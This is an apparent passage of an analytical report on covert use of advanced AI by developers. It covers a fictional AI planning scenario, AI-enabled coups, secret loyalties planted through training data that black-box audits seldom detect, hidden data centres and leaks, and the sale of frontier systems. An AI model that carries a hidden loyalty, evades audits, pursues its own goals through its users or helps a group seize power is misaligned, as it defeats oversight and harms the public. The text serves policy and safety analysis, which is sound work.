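The Omegas' caution is more realistic. They aren't sure what goals Prometheus will develop, so they keep it off the internet. They run its task software inside simulated computers with a single input and a single output, and wipe the memory after every task. They give up the huge market for computer games because a game runs on the customer's machine and might let Prometheus escape. A developer that doubts its system's safety would face the same trade-off, since the most profitable covert uses tend to give the system the most freedom.

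These precautions wouldn't protect the Omegas from bad advice. The Omegas come to treat Prometheus as an oracle and follow its recommendations about whom to bribe and which politicians to support. If Prometheus had goals of its own, it could pursue them through the Omegas without connecting to the internet.

### How AI could make a coup easier

The Omegas win power by manipulating elections, but a group could also seize it more directly. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to take over a government. Episode 46 of the podcast *AXRP* (2025), an interview with Davidson about the paper, begins with how people stage coups without AI. This background is useful because the paper's main concern is that AI could remove what usually makes coups hard.

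A leader who wants to ignore an election needs soldiers to control the streets and officials to keep collecting taxes, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials and obeyed whoever was in charge, the leader wouldn't need anyone's consent.

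The leader could automate the army and the civil service openly, and might present it as a way to save money or lives, but would have to conceal the plan to misuse them. Secrecy matters most before the automation is complete, because while people still hold most of the jobs, they can strike, resign or refuse to hand over control.

A **secret loyalty** is a hidden disposition in a model to serve a particular person or group. Someone with access to training could add examples that train the model to behave normally almost all the time but favour that person or group when it matters. The company then sells the model, and officials, generals and other companies come to rely on it. If the model also helps to train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them.

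The loyalty has to stay hidden, because customers wouldn't buy a model they knew was working for someone else. Secret loyalties also show why the second test is whether people know that a system is acting on them. A general who uses such a model knows it exists, and may talk to it every day, but doesn't know that it is steering decisions towards someone else's ends.

Researchers have begun to study how hard these loyalties are to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), they planted a loyalty in models of three sizes, then tried to detect it with black-box methods, which test a model's behavior without looking inside it. The methods seldom worked. They did better when the auditors knew whom the model was loyal to, but a real-world auditor would usually have to guess. Checking the training data for planted examples worked much better.

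If one employee acts alone, colleagues can inspect the data. This safeguard is weaker if the company's leaders are responsible, since they may decide who can see the data. An outside tester who can only ask the model questions is in the worst position, even though the public often relies on such testers.

**Exclusive access.** A few people might have sole use of a system far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to their company's next system. With nobody checking what they do, they gradually use it to consolidate their power. They wouldn't need the many human conspirators that a traditional coup requires, because copies of the system could do the planning and much of the work.

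Secrecy protects this advantage because other companies and governments can't prepare defences against abilities they haven't heard of, and colleagues who don't know about the system can't demand access to it. Exclusive access to the best model would also make it easier to plant secret loyalties in weaker models that the public uses, so a group could combine covert use with secret loyalties.

### Objections and replies

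One objection is that rivals are too close behind. If several companies have similar systems, any of them could help a government detect or resist an attempted coup. This is a good objection to the Omega plan, which takes years, but a weaker one to a fast coup. The conspirators need to be ahead of the government's defenders, who may have much weaker AI than the second-best developer. A rival company could help only if someone realised in time that help was needed. A secret loyalty depends on many people using the model, not on a technical lead.

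A short lead can also become more valuable as growth speeds up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a group that is on the same economic growth path as everyone else but further along it. If output doubles every year, a group that is three months ahead produces about 19% more than its followers. If output doubles every month, the same lead means it produces eight times as much. But growth that fast would require factories and power stations, not just software, to double that quickly too.

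Another objection is that software can't hold a city, and that chips, power stations and robots take time to build and are hard to hide. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how a leading company or country might turn a temporary advantage into a permanent one by buying rare minerals, semiconductor materials or land for power generation before others see how important these will become. Concealment helps here too, because sellers who knew the buyer's plans would charge more or refuse to sell.

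The people behind a coup could also take over what a state already has instead of building anything. The same paper warns that if AI systems control a country's weapons, someone could capture those systems with a backdoor, hidden instructions from an insider or a cyberattack. The risk depends on how much of the armed forces is automated. Soldiers who fly the planes themselves can refuse an order, so keeping people in those roles makes a country much safer from this kind of coup.

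Finally, a developer's own staff might refuse to take part or tell someone outside. They could notice a covert campaign because it needs computing power that others in the company want and leaves records on the company's machines. But as AI systems take over more of the staff's work, the conspirators have fewer people to win over. The danger of covert use is much lower at a company that still relies on human engineers to run its data centres than at one where an executive can give the order directly to copies of the AI system.

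A covert takeover is also risky for the people attempting it. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that they would make it very easy for AI systems to seize power for themselves, because they would have to trust the systems with the takeover and couldn't easily use other people to control them. The commenter adds that if AI took over a country and handed power back to its user, that would be evidence that the AI was obedient. Before the coup, though, nobody would know whether the system would hand power back, so even a selfish executive has a reason to hesitate.

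### When secrecy might seem justified

Some people might use a system covertly because they think it is the only way to prevent something worse. The Omegas join the project because they believe that someone less idealistic will otherwise build such a system first. The argument is more persuasive when the threat is specific. Suppose a developer learned that a reckless competitor was about to release a dangerous system, or that terrorists were close to making a new virus. A public warning would lead the culprits to hurry or hide. If the developer could secretly use its system to sabotage their work without hurting anyone, it would be hard to insist that the developer should do nothing because deception is wrong.

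A threat can justify covert use only if it is real, acting openly would not stop it, and the developer can be trusted with the power. It is easier to believe that these conditions hold than to show that they do.

Tegmark compares the Omegas to the physicists who joined the Manhattan Project. Many of those physicists feared, reasonably given what they knew, that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but Germany was far from having one. A developer that can't see its rival's best internal model could easily overestimate the rival in the same way.

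A mistaken decision to act covertly is more likely when several developers each judge the question separately. If each of five companies has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it must act in secret, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one will do so is 41%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the one who most overestimates the benefits is the one who acts. Companies could reduce the risk by comparing their evidence first, but a developer that wants to hide its system is unlikely to do that.

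Working openly also stops more threats than people who want secrecy tend to assume. A secret campaign to repair the flaws that Mythos Preview found would have been slower than Project Glasswing, since engineers would have had little reason to trust anonymous reports. The Zurich researchers said they could not do their study openly, but OpenAI had already used a downloaded copy of posts from the same forum to test how persuasive its models were. That method couldn't show how unsuspecting people would respond in a live argument, but the Zurich researchers might still have learned much of what they wanted without deceiving anyone.

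Covert action is a particularly poor way to stop a race. If a developer sabotaged a rival's training run and the rival traced the attack, the rival would learn that the developer had a powerful system and was willing to use it on competitors. It would then have a strong reason to hurry, and perhaps to retaliate. The rival might also blame a foreign government, which could start a more dangerous conflict. Covert use to stop an imminent attack is easier to justify because it can end when the threat does, whereas the Omegas' project has no end point. Tegmark finishes the excerpt with the team ruling the planet and asks what their plan is. The people they rule had no chance to ask that beforehand.

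### Who could hold a covert user to account

Several organisations could act against the Zurich researchers only once they knew about the experiment. The forum's moderators complained to the university. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, Reddit banned the accounts. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and its ethics committee moved to stricter reviews.

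The committee had seen the plans in advance. It told the researchers that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice wasn't binding, and Retraction Watch later reported that the researchers hadn't followed it. Swissinfo reported that the local data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling of users but had not opened a formal investigation. She first had to work out whether to investigate the university or individual researchers. It would be much harder to work out whom to investigate if a company were hiding behind shell firms, since this was unclear even when the people involved had described what they did.

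A developer's board, its shareholders, the courts and the government could punish covert use after discovering it. A warning or a fine might discourage a company from faking comments on a forum, but it would do little to stop people trying to take over the courts and the government, because if they succeeded nobody would be left to punish them. For covert uses on that scale, someone has to be able to refuse permission beforehand.

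A reader's comment under Retraction Watch's article cites the ethicist Sissela Bok, who argued that when people can't consent to a particular secret, they can still consent to the type of secret. For example, citizens can agree that a country may keep its war plans confidential without seeing the plans. Similarly, a legislature could decide openly which covert uses of AI it would allow, such as disrupting an attack in progress, and which officials must approve each use.

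An outside approval process would let a developer facing a real emergency seek permission for a covert operation. The developer would have to convince officials outside the company, who would have less to gain from the operation. Approval should not rest with one person or a single branch of government, because those officials could be plotting with the developer. Reviewers would also need their own technical staff, or they would have to depend on the developer to explain what its system was doing.

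### Covert use in the imagined case

The developer with a three-month lead couldn't carry out the Omega plan. The Omegas took about two years just to earn the trust of their news audience, and the rival would have a comparable system for most of that time. The developer's system also does AI research, and it might be no better than public models at making television or persuading voters, although it could help build a system that was better.

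Spying on the rival would be more tempting, because almost everything else the developer decides depends on the true size of its lead. A system that can write and test complicated code might be able to break into the rival's network and find out. But this would be a crime, and a rival that noticed would have good reason to believe it was in a desperate race. The developer could get some of the same information by asking a government or an independent evaluator to compare the two companies' systems confidentially.

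The three-month limit constrains a secret loyalty less than the other options, because the loyalty would keep working after the rival caught up. A few insiders could plant one in the developer's next public model. They would need access to the training process and confidence that no colleague would look closely at the training data. If the system already did most of the research, there would be fewer colleagues to look, and a copy of the system told to prepare the data might do so without objecting.

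The staff's disagreement about safety is another reason to avoid covert use. The developer would have to connect the system to the outside world, give it false identities and reward it for going unnoticed, even though some of the people who tested it aren't sure it can be trusted.

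## How long a secret system could stay secret

Unless the developer in the imagined case announces its system, its plans depend on keeping the system secret for a while. The developer may want to hide that the project exists, what the system can do, how it works, and what it is used for.

Different facts about a secret system come out at different times. Everyone knows that the leading companies are training new models, so the existence of such a project is barely a secret. An insider can reveal what a model can do in a single sentence about its test scores. Explaining how it works takes much more, since a rival would need the weights or a detailed account of the training. Outsiders would probably find it hardest to discover what the company uses the model for, because the same chips in the same building can be used to answer customers' questions or to design a successor.

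### Public-key cryptography and the atomic bomb

In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a practical form of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. His colleague James Ellis had worked out by 1970 that this was possible in principle. GCHQ kept the work classified. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in the United States in 1976, and three researchers at MIT described a method equivalent to Cocks's in 1977. GCHQ acknowledged its own discovery only in December 1997.

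GCHQ kept its discovery of the encryption method now called RSA secret for 24 years, but American researchers found the same method after about four. A developer that holds back a system to stay ahead cares mostly about the shorter period. The American work didn't expose GCHQ's, so a rival's success needn't reveal that someone else got there first.

A frontier model is harder to hide than Cocks's discovery, which was a short piece of mathematics that few people knew about and GCHQ hardly used. Rediscovery should also come sooner in AI, because companies know roughly what their rivals are trying to build, whereas the Americans who rediscovered Cocks's work didn't know anyone was ahead of them.

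The Manhattan Project is closer in scale. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and most of them didn't know what they were helping to make. The public found out when the United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. Soviet intelligence had known for years, partly through Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who passed on details of the design. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb.

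A halt in publishing can also reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and guessed that they were working on a bomb. This clue would be less useful for detecting a secret AI system, because the leading companies already publish little about how they build their best models.

The army had advantages in keeping the atomic bomb secret that a company lacks. It could read its workers' mail and house its scientists in a guarded town, and the wartime government asked newspapers to avoid the subject. An AI researcher can talk to a journalist or take a job with a competitor. But the army's secret was bound to end once it used the bomb, whereas a company can use a system for research indefinitely without doing anything so conspicuous.

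### How Mythos got out

The best-documented leak about an unreleased frontier model was an accident. On March 26, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone with some technical knowledge could read them without logging in. The software behind the company's website made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, and Anthropic blamed the exposure on human error.

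One file was a draft announcement of Claude Mythos. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the draft described the model as fully trained, more capable than any earlier Claude, and "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The draft also set out the plan to give defenders a head start. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing the model with early customers.

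Outsiders therefore learned that Mythos existed, roughly what it could do and how Anthropic planned to release it, but very little about how it worked. Five days later, the company accidentally published the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). Rivals could study how the tool was built, but the code didn't include the model it connects to, which runs on Anthropic's servers.

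Anthropic began using Mythos internally on February 24. The public found out 30 days later, 12 days before the official announcement. A company determined to hide a system could probably keep it secret for longer because, unlike Anthropic, it wouldn't draft a blog post about the model or let customers try it. Leaks are also a biased sample of secret systems, because they exclude the ones that stayed secret. The public learned of Model 2 from Anthropic's own risk report.

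### Staff, thieves and runaway agents

The fewer people who know a secret, the longer it is likely to last. Suppose that each person who knows has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any month, and that their decisions are independent. The secret then has a 17% chance of lasting six months if 300 people know it, and an 89% chance if 20 do. The true odds would depend on how alarmed the staff were and how well the law protected them if they spoke.

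Even a successful leak may tell outsiders little, as with the unnamed models that Mills's sources described. If an employee announced online that the company's AI was transforming research, it might sound like more product hype. Logs, examples of the system's work or internal messages would be more convincing, but they are riskier to take.

A thief who copied the weights could discover most of what the system can do but would have no reason to tell the public. A developer could therefore lose its advantage while the public still knew nothing, as happened with the atomic bomb. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a study that gave this warning about all the new American data centres. Restricting access isn't a complete defence either. Tech Trenches notes that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

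The system's own behaviour can also expose it. OpenAI hadn't planned to tell Hugging Face about its unreleased models in July, but the agents' attack led to public reports on what they could do. A developer that relies on thousands of copies to keep its project secret must be able to control them.

### Looking for hidden data centres

Researchers have tried to estimate how large an AI project someone could hide. They measure size in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines by comparing a chip's computing speed with that of Nvidia's H100. Most of this work concerns governments that might cheat on an international agreement to limit AI, but some of the methods would also apply to a company.

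Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, asked how small a data centre must be to avoid detection. They assessed the proposed detection methods for sites of different sizes, looking for features that would distinguish each site from an ordinary building. Cooling equipment was the best clue for satellite detection.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Detection when nobody hides the site |
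|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual on so small a building | Mostly possible |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a site the size of a 12-metre container | Nothing distinctive to see |

The 10 MW threshold comes from one program that classifies satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the threshold rests on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

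Electricity records are of limited help in finding a secret system. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw power steadily day and night, as data centres do, so an investigator could find a 10 MW load and still not know that it came from AI. A company can also spread its chips over several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore argues for tracking the chips themselves, noting that roughly 500 existing data centres already had enough power to host part of a distributed cluster.

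Chip sales provide a rough upper limit on how many chips a secret system could use. Koopmanschap and Barten start from an estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think more work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is still ten times as many as the developer in the imagined case has, so the limit rules out very little.

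All this becomes harder if the owner is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) concludes that intelligence services could probably find sites as small as 10,000. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that training with 100,000 on the seabed is technically feasible under demanding conditions, and that such a site would be much harder to detect once built. Sites in mines would be easier to maintain, and their construction may also be easier to conceal.

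The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, has estimated what share of the world's AI computing power China could hide. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* gives the 80% interval as 0.1% to 1.4%. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before an agreement with the United States, and that the Americans enforce the agreement competently but don't get unambiguous evidence of cheating. According to *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), written by a contributor to the project, a hidden programme with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI until it far surpasses people. The group says it is still very uncertain about covert projects and that its members had different intuitions.

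### Hidden work in a known building

A frontier developer already has large, publicly known data centres, so it only has to hide what some of the chips are doing, not the data centre itself. The decade in the Plan A estimate therefore has little bearing on a company that can use its ordinary data centres.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how a country could declare a data centre to inspectors but hide extra chips "in plain sight" in its server rooms, or move them between rooms during an inspection. A company could hide chips more easily, since outsiders have no general right to enter its data centres and count them.

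The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of known data centres from satellite images, permits, company statements and news reports. Its page *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, estimates that one data centre has the computing capacity of 199,000 H100 chips and 237 MW of power for its computers, but marks the likely user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a site might not show who uses it or how much.

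Outsiders could try to estimate how much computing power a company needs to serve its customers and subtract that from its total. Suppose a company has a million H100-equivalents, and outsiders can estimate the number serving customers to within 200,000. That margin of error is twice the size of the imagined developer's entire cluster. Outsiders might still notice large changes over time, especially if a company kept adding chips while its public products stayed the same.

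Cloud companies are better placed to notice a secret system because they own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer rents and how much power they draw, though it may not be able to tell what a particular program is for. It also has a very large contract to protect, which may discourage it from reporting what it sees.

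### Unexplained output, profit and filings

A hidden system should eventually make its owner unusually productive. If a company kept releasing models at regular intervals while its internal research sped up, each new model would be a bigger improvement than the last. Outsiders could infer that something had changed, but more chips or a good idea from a human researcher could have the same effect. The company could also hide the faster progress by releasing weaker versions.

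Profit is a poor clue to a secret system when a company is already growing quickly. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. The Omegas' first scheme, at $1 million a day, would have added about 1% to that revenue, which nobody would notice. Their later income of more than $100 million a day would have more than doubled it, and auditors would want to know where the money came from unless it went to a separate firm.

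A company must file a prospectus, called an S-1, disclosing its finances and risks before it can sell shares to the American public. National Law Review found that Anthropic's table of contractual obligations stayed blank through five confidential amendments and the first public version on October 26. The November 2 amendment gave a total of $895.4 billion. Most of this is presumably for computing power, since thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts the computing commitments alone at roughly $800 billion. Investors can infer that Anthropic expects to need an enormous number of chips, but not how many it will use for internal research.

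Anthropic's prospectus is more open about the aim of that research. thezvi reads "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, as the core of the business plan, and says the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. It is harder for an outsider to tell how far the company has got.

Even a confidential filing can leak. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* described the contents of the prospectus in late September, about four weeks before the company published it. A developer that stays private has no such filing to leak, but it has to raise its money elsewhere.

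### A training run moved from November to January

Anthropic's postponed training run is a useful test of what outsiders can check, because the company wants people to believe it delayed the run. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying on November 30 that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Anthropic's prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, which NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* attributes to worries that someone might steal the weights.

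The two statements are consistent, and the prospectus came out five weeks before the essay, so Anthropic didn't invent the delay for the essay. Misleading investors carries legal risk, so there probably was some delay, but the November date could have been a firm plan or an optimistic guess that the company would have missed anyway.

Physical evidence is unlikely to show whether Anthropic has delayed pretraining. The company could use the chips set aside for pretraining to serve customers or run experiments on existing models, so its data centres might draw as much power as before. The next model's release date won't help much either. A July 2027 release would fit either a January start and six months of work or a November start and eight months.

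Someone inside the company could check the training logs. According to Tech Trenches, METR had staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 to study how much AI was speeding up research. They left before the original November start date, and Anthropic redacted from the public account most of the evidence they had found most informative. Amodei says the company has since begun working with embedded evaluators, who could in principle confirm when pretraining starts.

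In early December, outsiders had good reason to believe that Anthropic had delayed something, weaker evidence about the length of the delay, and only the company's word for the reason. They would have much less evidence if a developer were training a model early and didn't want anyone to know.

### Could an intelligence explosion stay secret?

People who think a company could go through an intelligence explosion in secret point out that AI workers are easier to keep quiet than human ones. A few researchers could direct thousands of copies of an AI system. The company could record everything the copies did, erase their memories and prevent them from contacting anyone. It could also use AI to watch its employees' computers and confine each team to a small part of the project. The copies would run in data centres the company had already built for other reasons, and the explosion might take only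 a few months.

This argument is strongest late in the process, when AI systems do nearly all the work, but a company has to reach that stage first. At Anthropic in August, Claude led about a quarter of research and development under human supervision, so people were still involved in all of it. Those people would notice if research suddenly sped up. A company could move them to other projects or dismiss them, but a wave of unexplained departures would prompt questions from rivals and journalists and create former employees with a grievance.

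Funding is a smaller obstacle to secrecy than it used to be. Investors normally want to see products and customers, which a secret project can't easily show them. But thezvi found that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus. If an intelligence explosion cost $50 billion, the company could pay for it without showing investors a new model. It would still have to meet its $895.4 billion in obligations over time, so it couldn't let its public products fall far behind, though selling models weaker than the secret one might bring in enough.

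Foreign intelligence agencies are a more serious problem. A project that could change the balance of power would attract the best spies in the world, and the Manhattan Project couldn't keep spies out even in wartime. But a foreign government that learned of the project would probably keep quiet and start its own, leaving voters and most legislators in the developer's own country unaware of it.

The remaining doubt is whether progress would be fast enough. Doubling the speed of research would matter commercially, but it wouldn't be an intelligence explosion. If research speeds up gradually, rivals will probably speed up at about the same time, and some of the improvement will show up in products. A secret intelligence explosion therefore needs a large jump in research speed inside one company before others can match it. That is possible, but the published evidence doesn't show a jump of that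 size.

An ordinary delay is much easier to conceal. The imagined developer could plausibly keep the details of its system from the public for three to six months, judging by OpenAI's delay with GPT-4, but it couldn't count on keeping them from a capable intelligence agency for that long. Its rival should have a comparable system after three months, even without discovering the first one. If the rival also says nothing, two companies will have such systems without the public knowing.

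## Selling the system to the highest bidder

The developer in the imagined case could profit from its three-month lead by selling the system while nobody else has anything like it. Some bidders would want to use it, and others would pay mainly to keep it from a competitor or an enemy.

### What the buyer gets

The developer could sell the system's weights. The buyer would then run the system on its own chips and could retrain it however it liked.

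With an exclusive licence, the developer still owns the system but promises to supply only one customer. Lawyers distinguish this from a sole licence, which lets the owner keep using what it has licensed. A developer that granted a sole licence could keep running copies for its own research, and might use them to build a better system than the one the buyer was paying for.

An exclusive licence also doesn't always give the buyer sole use of a system. In September 2020 Microsoft announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's best language model at the time. Microsoft was the only outside company with the underlying model, but thousands of others could still use GPT-3 because OpenAI kept selling access through its API.

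A buyer could purchase the whole company, as Google did with DeepMind in 2014. The buyer would get the staff, training code and chip contracts along with the weights. The staff could still resign and start again elsewhere.

Finally, the developer could charge a high price for priority access, letting one customer use the system some months before anyone else. During those months, this works much like an exclusive licence.

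| Form of sale | What the buyer gets | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The file and full control over it | The knowledge of how to train another, and perhaps a hidden copy |
| Exclusive licence | Sole use, for a set time or purpose | Ownership, and control over safeguards if it hosts the system |
| The company | Weights, staff, code and contracts | Nothing, though its people may leave |
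| Priority access | Use of the system before other customers | The weights and the right to sell to everyone later |

If the developer hosts the system, it can watch for misuse and cut the customer off. Some buyers, such as governments, wouldn't want a private company to be able to read their military plans or switch off the system during a war. The highest bids are therefore likely to be for the weights, and selling those leaves the developer with the least control afterwards.

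### Why sell something so useful

A sale makes sense only if the system is worth more to the buyer than to the developer. This condition is hard to meet if the system does AI research, because the seller gives up the chance to build its successors. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported on a talk that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave his staff in late 2026. In one outcome he described, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, a developer's self-improving AI gains enough economic power to "melt everyone else's GPUs", meaning their AI chips. Altman called this outcome terrible, but a developer that wanted it and thought it was within reach would probably refuse any offer.

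Lack of cash is the simplest reason to sell. Frontier developers commit to paying for chips years ahead, and one that loses its investors' confidence could run out of money while holding a very valuable system. It could usually borrow or sell shares instead, but lenders would want to know what the company had, and a developer trying to keep its system secret couldn't easily tell them.

A buyer may also have resources the developer lacks. On the earlier figures, the imagined developer's 100,000 chips can run 400,000 copies of the system, so a buyer with a million similar chips could run four million. The system would probably be worth more to that buyer, though not ten times as much, because extra copies bring diminishing returns. A drug company could use the system's ideas in its laboratories and factories. Still, the developer could get much of the same benefit without a sale by renting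 chips or partnering with the drug company.

Fear of seizure is a stronger reason to sell because a partnership doesn't remove the risk. Fortune (2025), drawing on a book about OpenAI, reports that Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told his team in 2023 that they would build a bunker before releasing AGI. He expected governments to want the technology so much that its makers would need protection. Suppose a developer could earn $100 billion by keeping its system but saw a 40% chance that the government would take it without paying. Keeping the system would then be worth $60 billion on average, so the developer would do better to sell it for $70 billion.

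A developer might also try to protect itself by giving the government a small share of the company. In July 2026 OpenAI was in early talks about giving the Trump administration a 5% stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). The Ukrainian site Babel's *FT* report, a summary of Financial Times reporting, put OpenAI's value at $852 billion, which would make the stake worth about $43 billion. OpenAI hoped to ease its political difficulties, and its executives suggested that other leading American developers each put 5% of their shares into a public fund. Such a gift would leave the company in control of its models and give officials a financial reason not to damage it, but a government that wanted the models badly enough could accept losing the $43 billion.

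Bidders should be suspicious of any developer that wants to sell. The developer knows far more about the system than they do, and it would be especially keen to sell if it had found a serious fault or heard that a rival was about to overtake it. Economists call this problem adverse selection. Bidders who understand it will offer less, which makes the developers with the best systems even less willing to sell.

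### What the buyer can't check

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described a difficulty in selling information: buyers can't tell what it is worth until they see it, and once they have seen it they have no need to pay. The developer of an AI system can avoid part of this problem by letting a buyer use the system for a week through an API without handing over the weights.

A week of tests would reveal the system's capabilities much better than its flaws. In the experiments on secret loyalties, testers who could only question a model seldom found the loyalty that researchers had planted. A government could therefore pay billions for a system that still served the seller. The government would want to inspect the training data and weights first, but the seller wouldn't want to hand them over before being paid. If the two sides could agree on an inspector they both trusted, the inspector could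 examine the system on isolated machines.

Even if the auction failed, every bidder would learn that the system exists and, after testing it, roughly how good it is. The developer would have revealed its breakthrough to the organisations most able to copy it, while everyone else remained unprepared.

The buyer also can't confirm that the seller has deleted its own copy. It can watch technicians wipe the servers, but it can't search every drive that might hold another copy. Deleting the weights wouldn't help much if the staff still had the code and could train the system again in a few months. Buying the company solves more of this problem than buying only the weights, because the buyer can take over the code and the computers and offer the staff generous contracts.

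### Imitation from outputs

Rivals can erode an exclusive right without stealing anything, by training their own models on the system's answers. This is much cheaper than developing the ability from scratch, because the new model can learn from examples of good work.

In March 2023 researchers at Stanford used an OpenAI model to produce 52,000 examples for less than $500, then trained a small Meta model on them for less than $100. Their model, Alpaca, answered in a similar style to OpenAI's. Researchers at Berkeley later found that such imitations copied the style of a stronger model better than its abilities, and improved little on tasks that the examples didn't cover. So a few thousand answers won't reproduce a frontier system. Rivals can learn more from millions of answers, especially if these include the model's reasoning. That is why OpenAI hides its models' reasoning and others have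 tried to extract it.

Outputs from the hypothetical developer's system would be unusually revealing. If the system proposed a better way to train models, a competitor could use the idea without imitating the system.

Putting the system in a public product exposes it to this kind of copying, so exclusive rights are worth most to a buyer that plans to hide the system, such as an intelligence agency or a trading firm. An exclusive sale is therefore quite likely to lead to the internal or covert use described earlier, but by the buyer instead of the developer.

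### Lessons from the trade in software flaws

Governments and companies already buy dangerous secrets such as zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's maker. A working method of exploiting one can sell for millions of dollars. The seller faces Arrow's problem, because a buyer who sees the method no longer needs to pay for it. The seller could also secretly sell the same flaw to someone else.

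Brokers reduce these problems by testing the method themselves and building a reputation for honesty. Buyers often pay in instalments that stop if the maker fixes the flaw. Each extra user of the method makes the maker more likely to discover the flaw, so a seller who breaks a promise of exclusivity risks losing the remaining payments.

A buyer of an AI system could also pay in instalments that stop if a similar system appears elsewhere. But the payments could then stop because a rival had caught up independently, which the developer in the imagined case expects within three months. Zero-days usually stay secret for longer. RAND, an American research organisation, estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover only about 6% of the flaws in a typical stockpile within a year. A three-month monopoly on an AI system could still be worth a lot, but mainly to a buyer that could use it to get further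 ahead.

Auctioning a dangerous asset can go wrong when bidders don't trust the seller. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency up for auction. It gave some away to prove that they were genuine, and announced that losing bidders wouldn't get their money back. Hardly anyone bid. The group no longer expected to earn much by keeping the tools, and later published many of them for free. In May 2017 attackers used one in WannaCry, a worldwide attack that disrupted British hospitals.

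Someone who finds a zero-day can report it to the software's maker, which is safer than auctioning it. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, describes how Anthropic took this approach when it worked with security companies to fix the flaws that Mythos had found. A patch makes a zero-day nearly worthless to every attacker, but the owner of an AI research system has no equivalent option.

### An auction in which losing hurts

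Auction theory usually assumes that losing bidders are no worse off than before the auction. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) studies sales in which the losers suffer because of who wins. Its motivating case was Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union. Russia and the United States had no use for the missiles but feared that someone else would get them.

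In the model, buyer *i* gains π*ᵢ* from owning the object. If *i* gets it, each other buyer *j* loses α*ᵢⱼ*. If nobody gets it, everyone's payoff is zero.

Suppose two rival companies each gain 10 from owning an AI system and lose 15 if the other owns it, with all figures in billions of dollars. A company that wins at price *p* ends up with 10 − *p*, and one that loses ends up with −15, so each will bid up to 25. At that price, the winner ends up with 10 − 25 = −15, the same as the loser. Both would have been better off if the developer had never offered the system for sale. The companies lose 30 between them and the developer collects 25, so the sale leaves the three of them worse off by 5 in total.

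The developer can earn more by selling to nobody. It offers to withhold the system if both companies pay 15, and threatens that if only one refuses, it will sell the system to the other. A company that refuses loses 15 when the other gets the system, so paying 15 leaves it no worse off, and a tiny discount makes paying the better choice. The developer collects 30 and keeps the system, while both companies still end up at −15.

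The paper proves that no other selling procedure would earn more. Let α*ⁱ* be the largest loss that buyer *i* could suffer from someone else's ownership. If everyone knows everyone's gains and losses, the most a seller can earn, ignoring tiny discounts, is

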